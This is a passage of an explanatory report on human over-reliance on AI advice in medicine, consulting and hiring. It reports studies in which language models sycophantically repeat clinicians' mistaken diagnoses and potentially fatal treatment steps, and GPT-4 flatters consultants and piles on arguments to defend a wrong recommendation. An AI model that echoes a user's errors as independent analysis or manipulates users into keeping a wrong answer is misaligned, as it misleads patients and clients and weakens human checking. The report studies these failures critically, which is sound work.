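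The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinicians' decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 42 of these could have involved following unsafe advice, so most of the unjustified decisions must have been to ignore sound advice or follow it only in part.

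These figures are not a RAIR, because safe advice does not always correct an error, and a clinician who followed only part of it may have followed the part that mattered. The experts worked from the records and may not have known that a patient could not pay for a test or had refused a drug. Even so, if a hospital responded to the Lahore results by warning staff like these to trust the AI less, their decisions could get worse.

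## Physicians whose own opinion comes back as a second opinion

A second opinion is valuable because it is independent. Two doctors who assess a patient separately can each notice what the other missed, and if they reach the same diagnosis, both have more reason to believe it. A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion can lose this benefit by stating a view first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found that models repeated doctors' suggestions as part of their own analysis, which they call content steering. A doctor may take such an answer as confirmation, although part of it only repeats what the doctor typed.

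### How much agreement should count

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients and is right about 700 of them. An AI then diagnoses the same patients. An independent AI agrees with 80% of the doctor's right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones. A steered AI, which has seen the doctor's diagnoses, agrees with 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The percentages are invented, but they show how steering makes the AI's agreement weaker evidence that the doctor is right.

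| | Independent AI | Steered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the doctor is right (700 patients) | 560 | 665 |
| Agrees when the doctor is wrong (300 patients) | 30 | 180 |
| Chance that the doctor is right if the AI agrees | 560/590 = 95% | 665/845 = 79% |
| Chance that the doctor is right if the AI disagrees | 140/410 = 34% | 35/155 = 23% |

If the independent AI agrees, the doctor can be 95% sure instead of 70%. Agreement from the steered AI raises this only to 79%. The general rule is:

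odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the doctor is right ÷ chance of agreement if the doctor is wrong)

The odds start at 7 to 3. Agreement from the independent AI multiplies them by 8, and agreement from the steered AI multiplies them by about 1.6. An AI that always repeated the doctor's diagnosis would multiply them by 1, so its agreement would provide no evidence.

Disagreement from the steered AI is stronger evidence that the doctor is wrong, because the steered AI rarely contradicts the doctor. But it disputes only 120 of the doctor's 300 mistakes, while the independent AI disputes 270.

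Doctors and language models tend to make different mistakes when they work separately. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on more than 2,000 written cases. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those. Combining one physician's list with one model's list gave better results than either alone. Pairing two models helped less, because they agreed with each other more often than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

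### Measuring content steering

Lopez and colleagues used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which describe a patient and then explain how experts reached the diagnosis. They tested 21 variants of eight models. Many variants differed only in how much the model could reason before answering. Each variant listed possible diagnoses and next steps for every case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's reasoning, and the case with misleading reasoning.

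In one case, the patient had pernicious anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells caused by poor absorption of vitamin B12. The expert listed this among six possibilities and recommended B12 tests and a bone marrow biopsy. The misleading version omitted pernicious anaemia but kept the other five, and its recommendations were high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. The instructions told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

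A competent doctor and a competent model will agree on some diagnoses anyway, so overlap alone does not show steering. Lopez and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap that occurred when the model answered alone:

content steering = share of the clinician's items in the model's answer after seeing them − share in its answer alone

If a doctor lists six diagnoses, and the model names two of them without seeing the doctor's list and five after seeing it, steering is 5/6 − 2/6, or 50 percentage points.

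Content steering is harder for the user to notice than sycophancy. A doctor can discount a sycophantic model's assurance that she is right. But a steered model presents her suggestions as its own independent analysis, and she would have to see the answer it gives without her input to know where they came from. Lopez and colleagues suspect that training on user approval contributes to both steering and sycophancy.

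The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that contained at least three of the expert's diagnoses from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect on diagnoses ranged from about 11 points for one variant of Gemini 3 Pro to 49 points for a Qwen3 model. These figures don't show whether a model copied the expert's suggestions or adopted them for sound reasons.

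### Diagnoses that the doctor missed

On average, models included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often after expert input and 5.4 points less often after misleading input. The decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. Persuasion is a poor explanation for it, because the misleading input was a list that left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it.

| Right diagnosis on the model's list | Alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
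|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while the two Gemini 3 Pro variants barely changed. One possible reason for the declines is that the models were limited to three to seven diagnoses, so each one they took from the clinician could push out one of their own.

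The average decline may understate the risk for a new patient. Some of the cases appeared before the models' training data ended, so a model might have reproduced the published answer from that data. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent advantage on older cases overall. However, misleading input lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 66.0% to 58.5% on cases from after its training cutoff, while its score on earlier cases barely changed (74.8% before the input and 75.8% after). Most other models did not show such a clear difference.

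The team also gave GPT-4o the answers that real doctors had written in the earlier trial by Everett and colleagues. In 25 of the 92 submissions, spread over five cases, the doctor had missed both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time in three of these cases. In the fourth, its rate of doing so fell from 100% without the doctors' answers to 77.5% with them, and in the fifth it fell from 90% to 2.2%. Nine of the 14 doctors who submitted an answer to the fifth case had missed the diagnosis.

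Models also give more weight to an opinion when it comes from a doctor. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, asked seven models to diagnose 1,035 cases. They then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong answer. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when the opinion came from clinicians. The two messages also differed in wording, but when the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini was still less accurate with the clinicians' opinion (64.9% against 71.8%).

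The four medical models in the test were no safer than the three general ones. On the largest set of cases, the difference between the effects of clinicians' and neighbours' advice was greater for each medical model than for any general model. Trusting clinicians more than neighbours is sensible, but it becomes a problem when the clinician asking for a second opinion is the one who made the mistake.

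### Repeating harmful advice

The misleading input also contained 246 next steps that could harm the patient. Clinicians rated each one's possible harm, from mild to fatal. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps a model proposed in at least one of its 20 runs, and how many in more than half.

| Possible harm | Proposed in at least one run | Proposed in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|
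| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The figures are averages across all variants, which differed widely. GPT-4o proposed 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning proposed 11%. A model might have suggested some of these steps without being steered. Gemini's overlap with the harmful steps was hardly higher than when it answered alone.

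The study simulated the doctor's side of the conversation, and no doctor read the answers, so it measured how models behave, not how far doctors rely on them. A doctor might reject a dangerous step when the model repeats it, or might carry it out with more confidence. The trials with planted errors suggest that many physicians accept wrong advice, but in those trials the mistake came from the AI. Doctors may find it harder to reject their own mistake when the AI appears to confirm it.

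### Repeated runs and stated doubts

The right-hand column of the table above suggests a remedy. Because models sample their words, a harmful step may appear in one answer and not in the next. A hospital could run the same request 20 times and show the doctor only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This would have removed 58% to 84% of the harmful steps, depending on how serious they were, but also 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had recommended.

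These reductions overstate the benefit to a doctor who would otherwise ask once. A step that appears in two of 20 runs counts fully in the table's left-hand column, but a doctor who asks once has only a 10% chance of seeing it. A vote can also make a frequent mistake more likely to reach the doctor. If a model proposes a harmful step 60% of the time, the step will win a vote over 20 runs about 76% of the time. With the vote, GPT-4o would still have proposed 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

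An easier remedy is to tell the model that the doctor may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues put a statement before the clinician's reasoning. It began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an unbiased analysis. They also tried describing the user as an inexperienced, error-prone clinician, and using both approaches together. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

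With the statement, misleading input no longer made any of the three models less likely to include the right diagnosis than when the model answered alone, and expert input still helped. Averaged over the remedies and models, the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. Potentially fatal steps were harder to suppress. GPT-5 proposed 41% of them at least once without a remedy, and between 37% and 52% with one.

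The supplement's example of this prompt lists the right diagnosis and sensible tests where the misleading reasoning should be. This is probably a copying mistake in the document, because models that had received that list should have scored about as well as they did after expert input, but they scored much lower.

It is also unclear which part of the statement helped. The original instructions had already asked for an independent analysis, so the admission of doubt probably made a difference, but repeating the request right beside the doctor's opinion may have helped too. Doctors who are confident and wrong will not think to add such a statement. Hospital software could add it to every message with little apparent downside, since the models still made good use of expert input.

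### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

Lopez's study grew out of Everett and colleagues' trial of 70 clinicians. Some of them answered before they saw the AI's analysis, then pasted their assessment into the chat along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case before considering their input, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that it did not seem to do so.

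To check, Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the AI's supposedly independent analyses, half from each group, with the clinicians' initial answers. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the clinician's answer, and 3% of the time when it had seen only the case. The sample was small and covered only two of the trial's six cases, but the difference is too large to be a coincidence.

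After the trial, 97% of the clinicians who had answered first and 96% of those who had seen the AI's analysis first said that its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. The survey did not measure how much their confidence had risen. The clinicians who had answered first had less reason to feel reassured, because the AI had often repeated the answers they shared with it.

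Total scores in the two groups did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They may have benefited from an analysis that their own views had not influenced. They may also have deferred to the AI more because its analysis came first, which would have raised their scores on cases where it was usually right. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

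Consulting the AI first keeps its answer independent of the doctor's opinion, but the answer may then influence the doctor. A doctor can keep both independent by writing down a diagnosis, then giving the AI only the facts of the case and comparing the two answers. Neither group in the trial did this. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the doctor gets the AI's list of diagnoses before entering their own reasoning.

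### When the doctor is right

A model that ignored doctors completely would lose useful information. On average, sharing a list that included the right diagnosis improved the models' performance by 20.4 points, and sharing a list without it lowered it by 5.4. By that measure, doctors should share their lists if the right diagnosis is on them more than about 21% of the time, which is presumably true for most doctors.

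But that calculation measures how good the model's list is, not how much the doctor learns from it. If the right diagnosis is already on her list, she gains little from seeing it on the model's. She needs the model most when she has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases sharing her list made the model less likely to supply it.

The ranking of the diagnoses is better evidence of a real benefit. After expert input, all 21 variants ranked the right diagnosis first more often. A doctor considering six possibilities needs to know which is most likely, and a model cannot determine that simply by copying her list. The list may still have helped, since recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it.

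Lopez and colleagues also tested how models respond when a simulated doctor argues with their diagnosis. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly. The results have the same form as RAIR and RSR, except that the model makes the decision and the doctor gives the advice.

| | Switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Kept the right diagnosis |
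|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 93–94% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement didn't show whether the doctor was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was far better at rejecting wrong arguments, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct ones. Companies have since released newer models, and a hospital would have to test each one to know whether it tends to accept wrong arguments or reject correct ones.

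A model's openness to doctors' opinions can be more useful when it hears from several doctors at once. Fang and colleagues told models how many members of a panel of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis, with the rest supporting a wrong one. In a test that kept the earlier conversation the same, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% with one supporter to 90.0% with four. If the five have judged the case separately, their votes are evidence that a model should take into account. A doctor who reports only her own view adds a single vote that she already knows.

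An earlier opinion can also influence human colleagues. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore and colleagues had specialists examine samples of moles and similar skin growths, some with another doctor's diagnosis attached. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the earlier diagnosis drew specialists away from correct answers, even those who had said that such information did not influence them at all. Most of the specialists preferred to see the earlier diagnosis, but Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding it when the aim is an independent opinion.

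A doctor can, in principle, easily hide an opinion from a language model by opening a new chat and describing only the patient. The results of both studies are no reason to hold back a symptom or a test result, because the simulated doctors offered opinions about facts that the model already had. It is harder to keep opinions from an AI system that reads the patient's medical record, because the record usually contains the diagnoses of every previous doctor.

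## Consultants who checked AI answers by arguing with them

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask it how it reached a figure, point out a mistake or suggest an alternative, then decide from the reply whether to believe the answer. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On one business case, consultants with GPT-4 chose the right answer less often than those without it. Researchers later studied the chats and found that when consultants challenged the model's recommendation, it usually gave them more arguments for the same recommendation.

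### Tasks that GPT-4 did well

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023, reports the experiment. Every consultant first completed a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training that consisted of videos and documents on how to write effective prompts.

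About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing customers into segments, and writing a press release. Business school students graded the answers.

| New shoe | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

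GPT-4 raised the quality of the work by about a third, and consultants who had done poorly on the first task gained the most. Specialists in shoe design also graded the answers and found an even larger improvement.

### A spreadsheet that suggested the wrong brand

The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people at the company. BCG uses similar cases in its job interviews. The researchers adapted this one so that the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, while details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. They had tested the case several times to make sure that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone pasted in the instructions and all the material.

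| Clothing brands | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Quality of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

This experiment measures harm better than the Lahore trial of physicians or Dratsch's mammogram study because it included a group without AI. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 159 chose the right brand. About 206 would have if they had done as well as the group without it. Nobody recorded an answer before using the model, so the results don't give a relative self-reliance score, but they do suggest a minimum for the harm. GPT-4 misled about 23% of the consultants who would have been right alone if it helped nobody, and more if it helped some.

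The participants were professionals doing familiar work, and they had a stake in the result. Those who made an honest effort received recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost it, and BCG told the supervisors of the top 20% how well they had done. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the suspicion that over-reliance mainly affects crowdworkers who have no such stake. It is less informative about senior staff, because the participants were early in their careers and about half had been at the firm for a year or less.

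Consultants with GPT-4 also stopped sooner, although they were free to use the remaining time. BCG doesn't evaluate staff on how quickly they work as long as they meet the deadline, so the consultants had little to gain professionally by finishing early. The shorter times are consistent with automation bias. The experiment does not show what the consultants skipped, but the decisive details were in the interview notes, which they could easily have relied on the model to read.

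The trained group did worse than the group that had only GPT-4, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level and could be due to chance. The training, which covered how to get better answers from the model, may have made people faster and more confident without helping them recognise a wrong recommendation. Skitka's students, by contrast, had learned specifically about the errors people make with automation, and they followed fewer wrong instructions afterwards. A company that offers its staff "AI training" should know whether it teaches them to get better answers or to avoid these errors.

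The last row of the table should concern managers who review such work. BCG consultants and business school students graded how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3. GPT-4 raised this to about 7, after adjustment for the consultants' backgrounds. Consultants without AI who chose the right brand averaged just under 6. The figure of 7 is rough because only 105 people across all three groups chose wrongly. Still, it suggests that a manager who judged the reports by their reasoning could well have preferred a wrong report written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

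Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They suggest that a model's excellent work on one task makes its failure on the next harder to anticipate. This is plausible, but each consultant did only one of the two sets of tasks, so the experiment cannot show that getting good AI answers on the shoe tasks makes people less careful when they use AI on the brand tasks.

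The finding about what GPT-4 could do is out of date, because the consultants used the version available in April 2023 and AI companies have since released much stronger models, which may well handle this case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. The fall of 19 percentage points came from a single case that the researchers chose knowing the model would fail on it, so it does not estimate how often AI damages consulting work. The consultants' difficulty in telling a good answer from a bad one is likely to last longer than the model's failure on this case, since better models make fewer mistakes but the mistakes still appear in the same competent prose.

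### Replies to consultants who objected

Some consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answer by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or pushing back against its recommendation. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, analysed the chats about the clothing brands. They went through the logs exchange by exchange and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Walsh describes the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

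They grouped the tactics under the three headings of classical rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and setting out calculations in a conspicuous way.
- Appeals to logic included new comparisons, precise-looking figures and restatements of the analysis that led to the same conclusion.
- Appeals to emotion included praising the consultant's point, echoing the consultant's words and writing about what "we" should do.

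One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a remark that the consultant did not seem to have supplied any financial data. Another included a statement that the consultant's assessment was correct. Most readers would not find either reply aggressive. According to Walsh, the model usually began by adding statistics and other information to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more apologetic and flattering, and if the questions continued, the replies used a wider range of tactics. The recommendation stayed the same. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

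The published summaries disagree about the size of the study. Walsh describes 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole's *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244 consultants. The two groups that had GPT-4 for this case total 244. The prompts probably came from all of them, because 72 people would each have had to send about 60 in less than half an hour, compared with about 18 each for 244 people. Most likely, 244 consultants used the model and 72 of them tried to validate its answer in the chat. If so, about 70% never challenged it there, though they may have checked its work against the case materials.

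*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes one possible reason for such restraint. In its experiments, people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. Some believed the partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

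This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, where labeling advice "human" or "AI" made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. But those participants read a single reply and could not respond to it. If people accept more from an AI because they argue with it less, the label should matter only when they can argue back. Exercise times are also trivial compared with a client's investment, and a consultant has better reasons to object.

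Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on learning and technology, objects to the study by Randazzo and colleagues. He points out that the model it tested dates from 2023, doubts that the business case has one correct answer, and thinks a model told to validate its answer simply responds as people do when they have to defend their work. The doubt about the correct answer is fairly weak, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand. The date matters more, because companies have since changed how they train models to handle objections.

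Downes is also right that some of this behaviour is reasonable. A consultant who asks why the model chose a brand is asking for an argument for that brand, and a good analyst would give one. Most of the tactics on the list, such as citing figures (an appeal to logic) or admitting a small error (an appeal to credibility), would be fine if the recommendation were right. The behaviour is harmful here because the researchers designed the case so that the model's natural answer was wrong.

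The escalation is harder to interpret than the headlines suggest. A longer conversation has room for more tactics, so persistent consultants would have seen more of them even if their objections had no effect on the model's style. They may also have persisted because the early replies were unconvincing. Walsh does not report how many of the 72 finally recommended the wrong brand. Without that figure, and a comparison with similar consultants who checked another way, the chats show that the model kept defending its answer but not how many people it persuaded.

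The model's persistence also has a simpler explanation than a drive to persuade. Each reply continued a conversation that already contained the misleading spreadsheet, the model's own recommendation and its reasons. Unless the consultant pointed to the decisive detail in the interviews, a challenge added only an expression of doubt, and the same material was likely to lead the model to recommend the same brand. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study, attributes the behaviour to design aimed at adoption and keeping users engaged. Preference training may well have contributed to the flattering tone, but chat logs from one model are not enough to establish that it caused the persistence.

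### Why more information is persuasive

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* highlights one of the tactics, overwhelming users with data and analyses they had not requested. Recent persuasion research gives some support to the idea that the quantity of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the humans had chosen their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000.

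Several findings suggested that the AI's advantage came from giving more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. These conversations were about opinions and, in one study, donations to charity, so nobody was trying to check an analysis. But consultants face the same imbalance, because GPT-4 could answer a one-line objection in seconds with a page of comparisons that would take them much longer to check. Asking for short answers might therefore help, though the experiments did not test this on people who were checking facts.

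### What a change of answer is worth

The work on sycophancy showed that some models have the opposite fault and abandon correct answers when a user objects. University of Arizona researchers studied this in long conversations with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven were more likely to accept false statements about obscure topics than about well-known ones, according to the university's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a user who stopped one message earlier could have gotten the opposite answer.

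Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. This is useful only if the models also keep their correct answers when challenged. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted every correction from a simulated doctor but kept only 3% of its correct diagnoses when the doctor disputed them.

Those results can be used to calculate how much a user learns from an argument with a model. Suppose a model's first answers are right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user disputes every one, always proposing the wrong alternative when the model is right and the right one when it is wrong. If the models respond as they did to the simulated doctor, the results are approximately these:

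| After the user disputes all 100 answers | GPT-4o | GPT-5 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer | 2 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Gives up a wrong answer | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Chance that the first answer was right if the model gives way | 78/98 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Chance that the first answer was right if the model stands by it | 2/2, but this rarely happens | 75/90 = 83% |

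Before the argument, the user could be 80% sure of any answer. When GPT-4o changes its answer, the user can still be 80% sure of the first one, because GPT-4o does so almost regardless of who is right. When GPT-5 keeps its answer, the user's confidence should rise only to 83%, and 15 of GPT-5's 20 mistakes remain. It is more informative when GPT-5 changes its answer, because the first answer is then as likely to be right as wrong. That is a good reason to look again, but the user has to settle the matter some other way.

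The example makes the conversation look more useful than it would be in practice, because the user supplies the right alternative whenever the model is wrong. A consultant who already knew the right brand would not need to ask. Someone who only suspects a problem can usually say only that the answer seems doubtful, which gives the model no new information.

Few users know how their model responds to pressure. The reply "I have reviewed the analysis and the recommendation stands" could come from a model that has found no error or from one that would defend almost anything. The replies in the BCG chats were even harder to interpret, because the model could agree warmly with an objection and still keep its recommendation. A consultant could take the agreement as a sign that the model had considered the point.

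### Checks outside the conversation

A check is useful only if it can give a different result when the answer is wrong. In consulting, such a check usually means going back to the source data, redoing a calculation or asking a colleague, and each finds different mistakes.

In a hypothetical version of the case, the spreadsheet shows one brand growing by 20% a year, but a sales manager mentions in an interview that a single retailer placed most of the new orders and is about to stop. A consultant who recalculates the growth rate will get 20% and may feel reassured. Recalculation finds invented figures and faulty sums, but the model's error here is leaving out the interview, which the consultant can discover only by reading the notes. Asking the model for more evidence could make things worse, because it might produce more growth figures, all accurate.

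A colleague can help if they form their own view. Someone who reads only the finished report will see the kind of argument that graders rated highly even when it recommended the wrong brand. It would be better to give the colleague the spreadsheet and the interviews, ask which brand they would choose, and then compare the two recommendations. The same reasoning supports hiding an earlier diagnosis from a doctor giving a second opinion.

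These checks take time, and saving time is a large part of the reason to use AI. In the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes earlier than those without it. Reading the interview notes carefully might have used up most of that time. A firm could reasonably accept an unchecked list of names for a shoe, where a bad suggestion does little harm, and still insist that someone read the sources before it tells a client where to invest.

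Talking to the model can still help consultants find what to check. A consultant might ask which interview supports a claim and then read that interview, or ask for the strongest case for another brand and then test it against the spreadsheet. In both cases the evidence comes from the documents, and the model's reply only shortens the search.

Walsh reports that the researchers also recommend checking facts outside the chat, training employees to recognise persuasive tactics, and asking the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident ones. The last suggestion seems doubtful, because a machine-like style did not make sycophantic advice any less persuasive in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training may help, but the list of tactics includes apologies and supporting data, so it could also teach people to distrust good answers.

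The researchers' main proposal for organisations is to have other AI systems, which they call judge agents, criticise the first one's output. A fresh system has some advantage over the original chat because it has not recommended a brand earlier in the conversation. However, it may repeat the first system's error when given the same misleading spreadsheet, since different models can make the same mistakes. A firm could test this by giving the judge agents old cases with known errors and counting how many errors they catch and how many sound answers they reject.

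### What workers report about their own checking

The BCG experiment covers a single firm and an old model. Surveys cover a wider range of jobs but rely on self-reports. The best known is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 times they had used it for work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking information and fitting the AI's answers into their work.

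The survey recorded trust in AI and critical thinking at the same time, so it cannot show that trust makes people think less, though the result is often read that way. People may be confident in AI mainly on easy tasks, such as tidying up an email, that need little critical thought with or without it. In that case, low effort would be sensible and would not be evidence of over-reliance. The survey also did not establish whether the AI's answers were right, so it cannot separate workers who wisely accepted a good answer from those who missed a bad one.

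Self-reports are particularly unreliable for studying checking, because people can sincerely misremember what they checked, as some of Mosier's pilots did. A consultant who asked GPT-4 whether it was sure and got back a page of supporting figures could truthfully report having questioned the output. The BCG measurements of time and correctness are more reliable because they don't depend on memory. A study of checking at work could go further by recording which source documents people open, planting known errors in some answers, and comparing staff who question the model with staff who go to the documents.

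Theories about the longer-term effects on managers go beyond these measurements. University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theoretical paper in which Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers under time pressure may use AI as a shortcut and gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. Managers who have to justify their decisions could instead improve their judgement by working out what the AI fails to explain. There is reason for caution about this second prediction, because telling Mosier's pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The BCG chats also suggest that a manager may not notice a gap in the explanation if the model answers fluently every time someone asks.

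## Recruiters shown racially biased recommendations

A recruiter can't tell from one shortlist whether a hiring system favours a group. That requires comparing how the system treats many applicants, whereas a consultant who doubts an AI's recommendation can go back to the interview notes. Yet impartiality is a common reason for buying hiring software. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that AI hiring tools were first promoted as objective and therefore fairer, and workers who fear a prejudiced boss sometimes expect the same of them.

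The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. The university's researchers tested whether this safeguard would remove an AI's racial bias, and found that people mostly reproduced the bias. Their participants were not recruiters, though, and studies of professionals have had more mixed results.

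### Equal candidates and a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations. Half were well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half were low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth, a man with the wrong work history for the job, was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch people who weren't paying attention.

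To make the other four equally qualified, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. They signalled race through names, such as Gary O'Brien, and memberships, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

The researchers also wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to control how biased they were. A neutral AI recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the level of moderate bias, the researchers ran CVs through three real language models that rank documents by how well they match a job description. On average, these models favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time, so the moderately biased AI did too. A reversed version favoured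 the other group equally often.

Everyone chose once without AI, then three times with it. The table gives the estimated share of choices that included both white candidates and only one of the others.

| The AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 25% | 23% |
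| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Chance could explain the difference between no AI and neutral AI, even for the low-paid jobs. It could also explain a few of the shifts under moderate bias, but not those under severe bias. People followed the AI about as closely when it favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates as when it favoured white ones. This makes it unlikely that they mainly used the advice as an excuse to act on a prejudice they already had.

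The 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten of the people chosen for interview were white. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so every valid choice contained two from one group and one from the other. The figures can be turned into each candidate's chance of an interview:

white candidate: 0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × ½ = 95%

other candidate: 0.904 × ½ + 0.096 × 1 = 55%

The second chance is 58% of the first. Under a rule of thumb from US guidelines, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers also use this rule as a reference point. With the moderately biased AI, which copied the bias of real models, the chances for well-paid jobs were 88% and 63%, a ratio of 71%. Without AI, the ratio was 99%.

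All four candidates were equally good, so nobody who followed the AI picked a worse one. This means the study can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense, or relative self-reliance. Participants needed a way to break the tie, and following the AI is a reasonable one for a single vacancy. The harm appears only when many people break ties in the same direction. Real applicants usually differ more, which gives recruiters other reasons to choose and may weaken the AI's influence.

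### Bias tests, doubts and hiring experience

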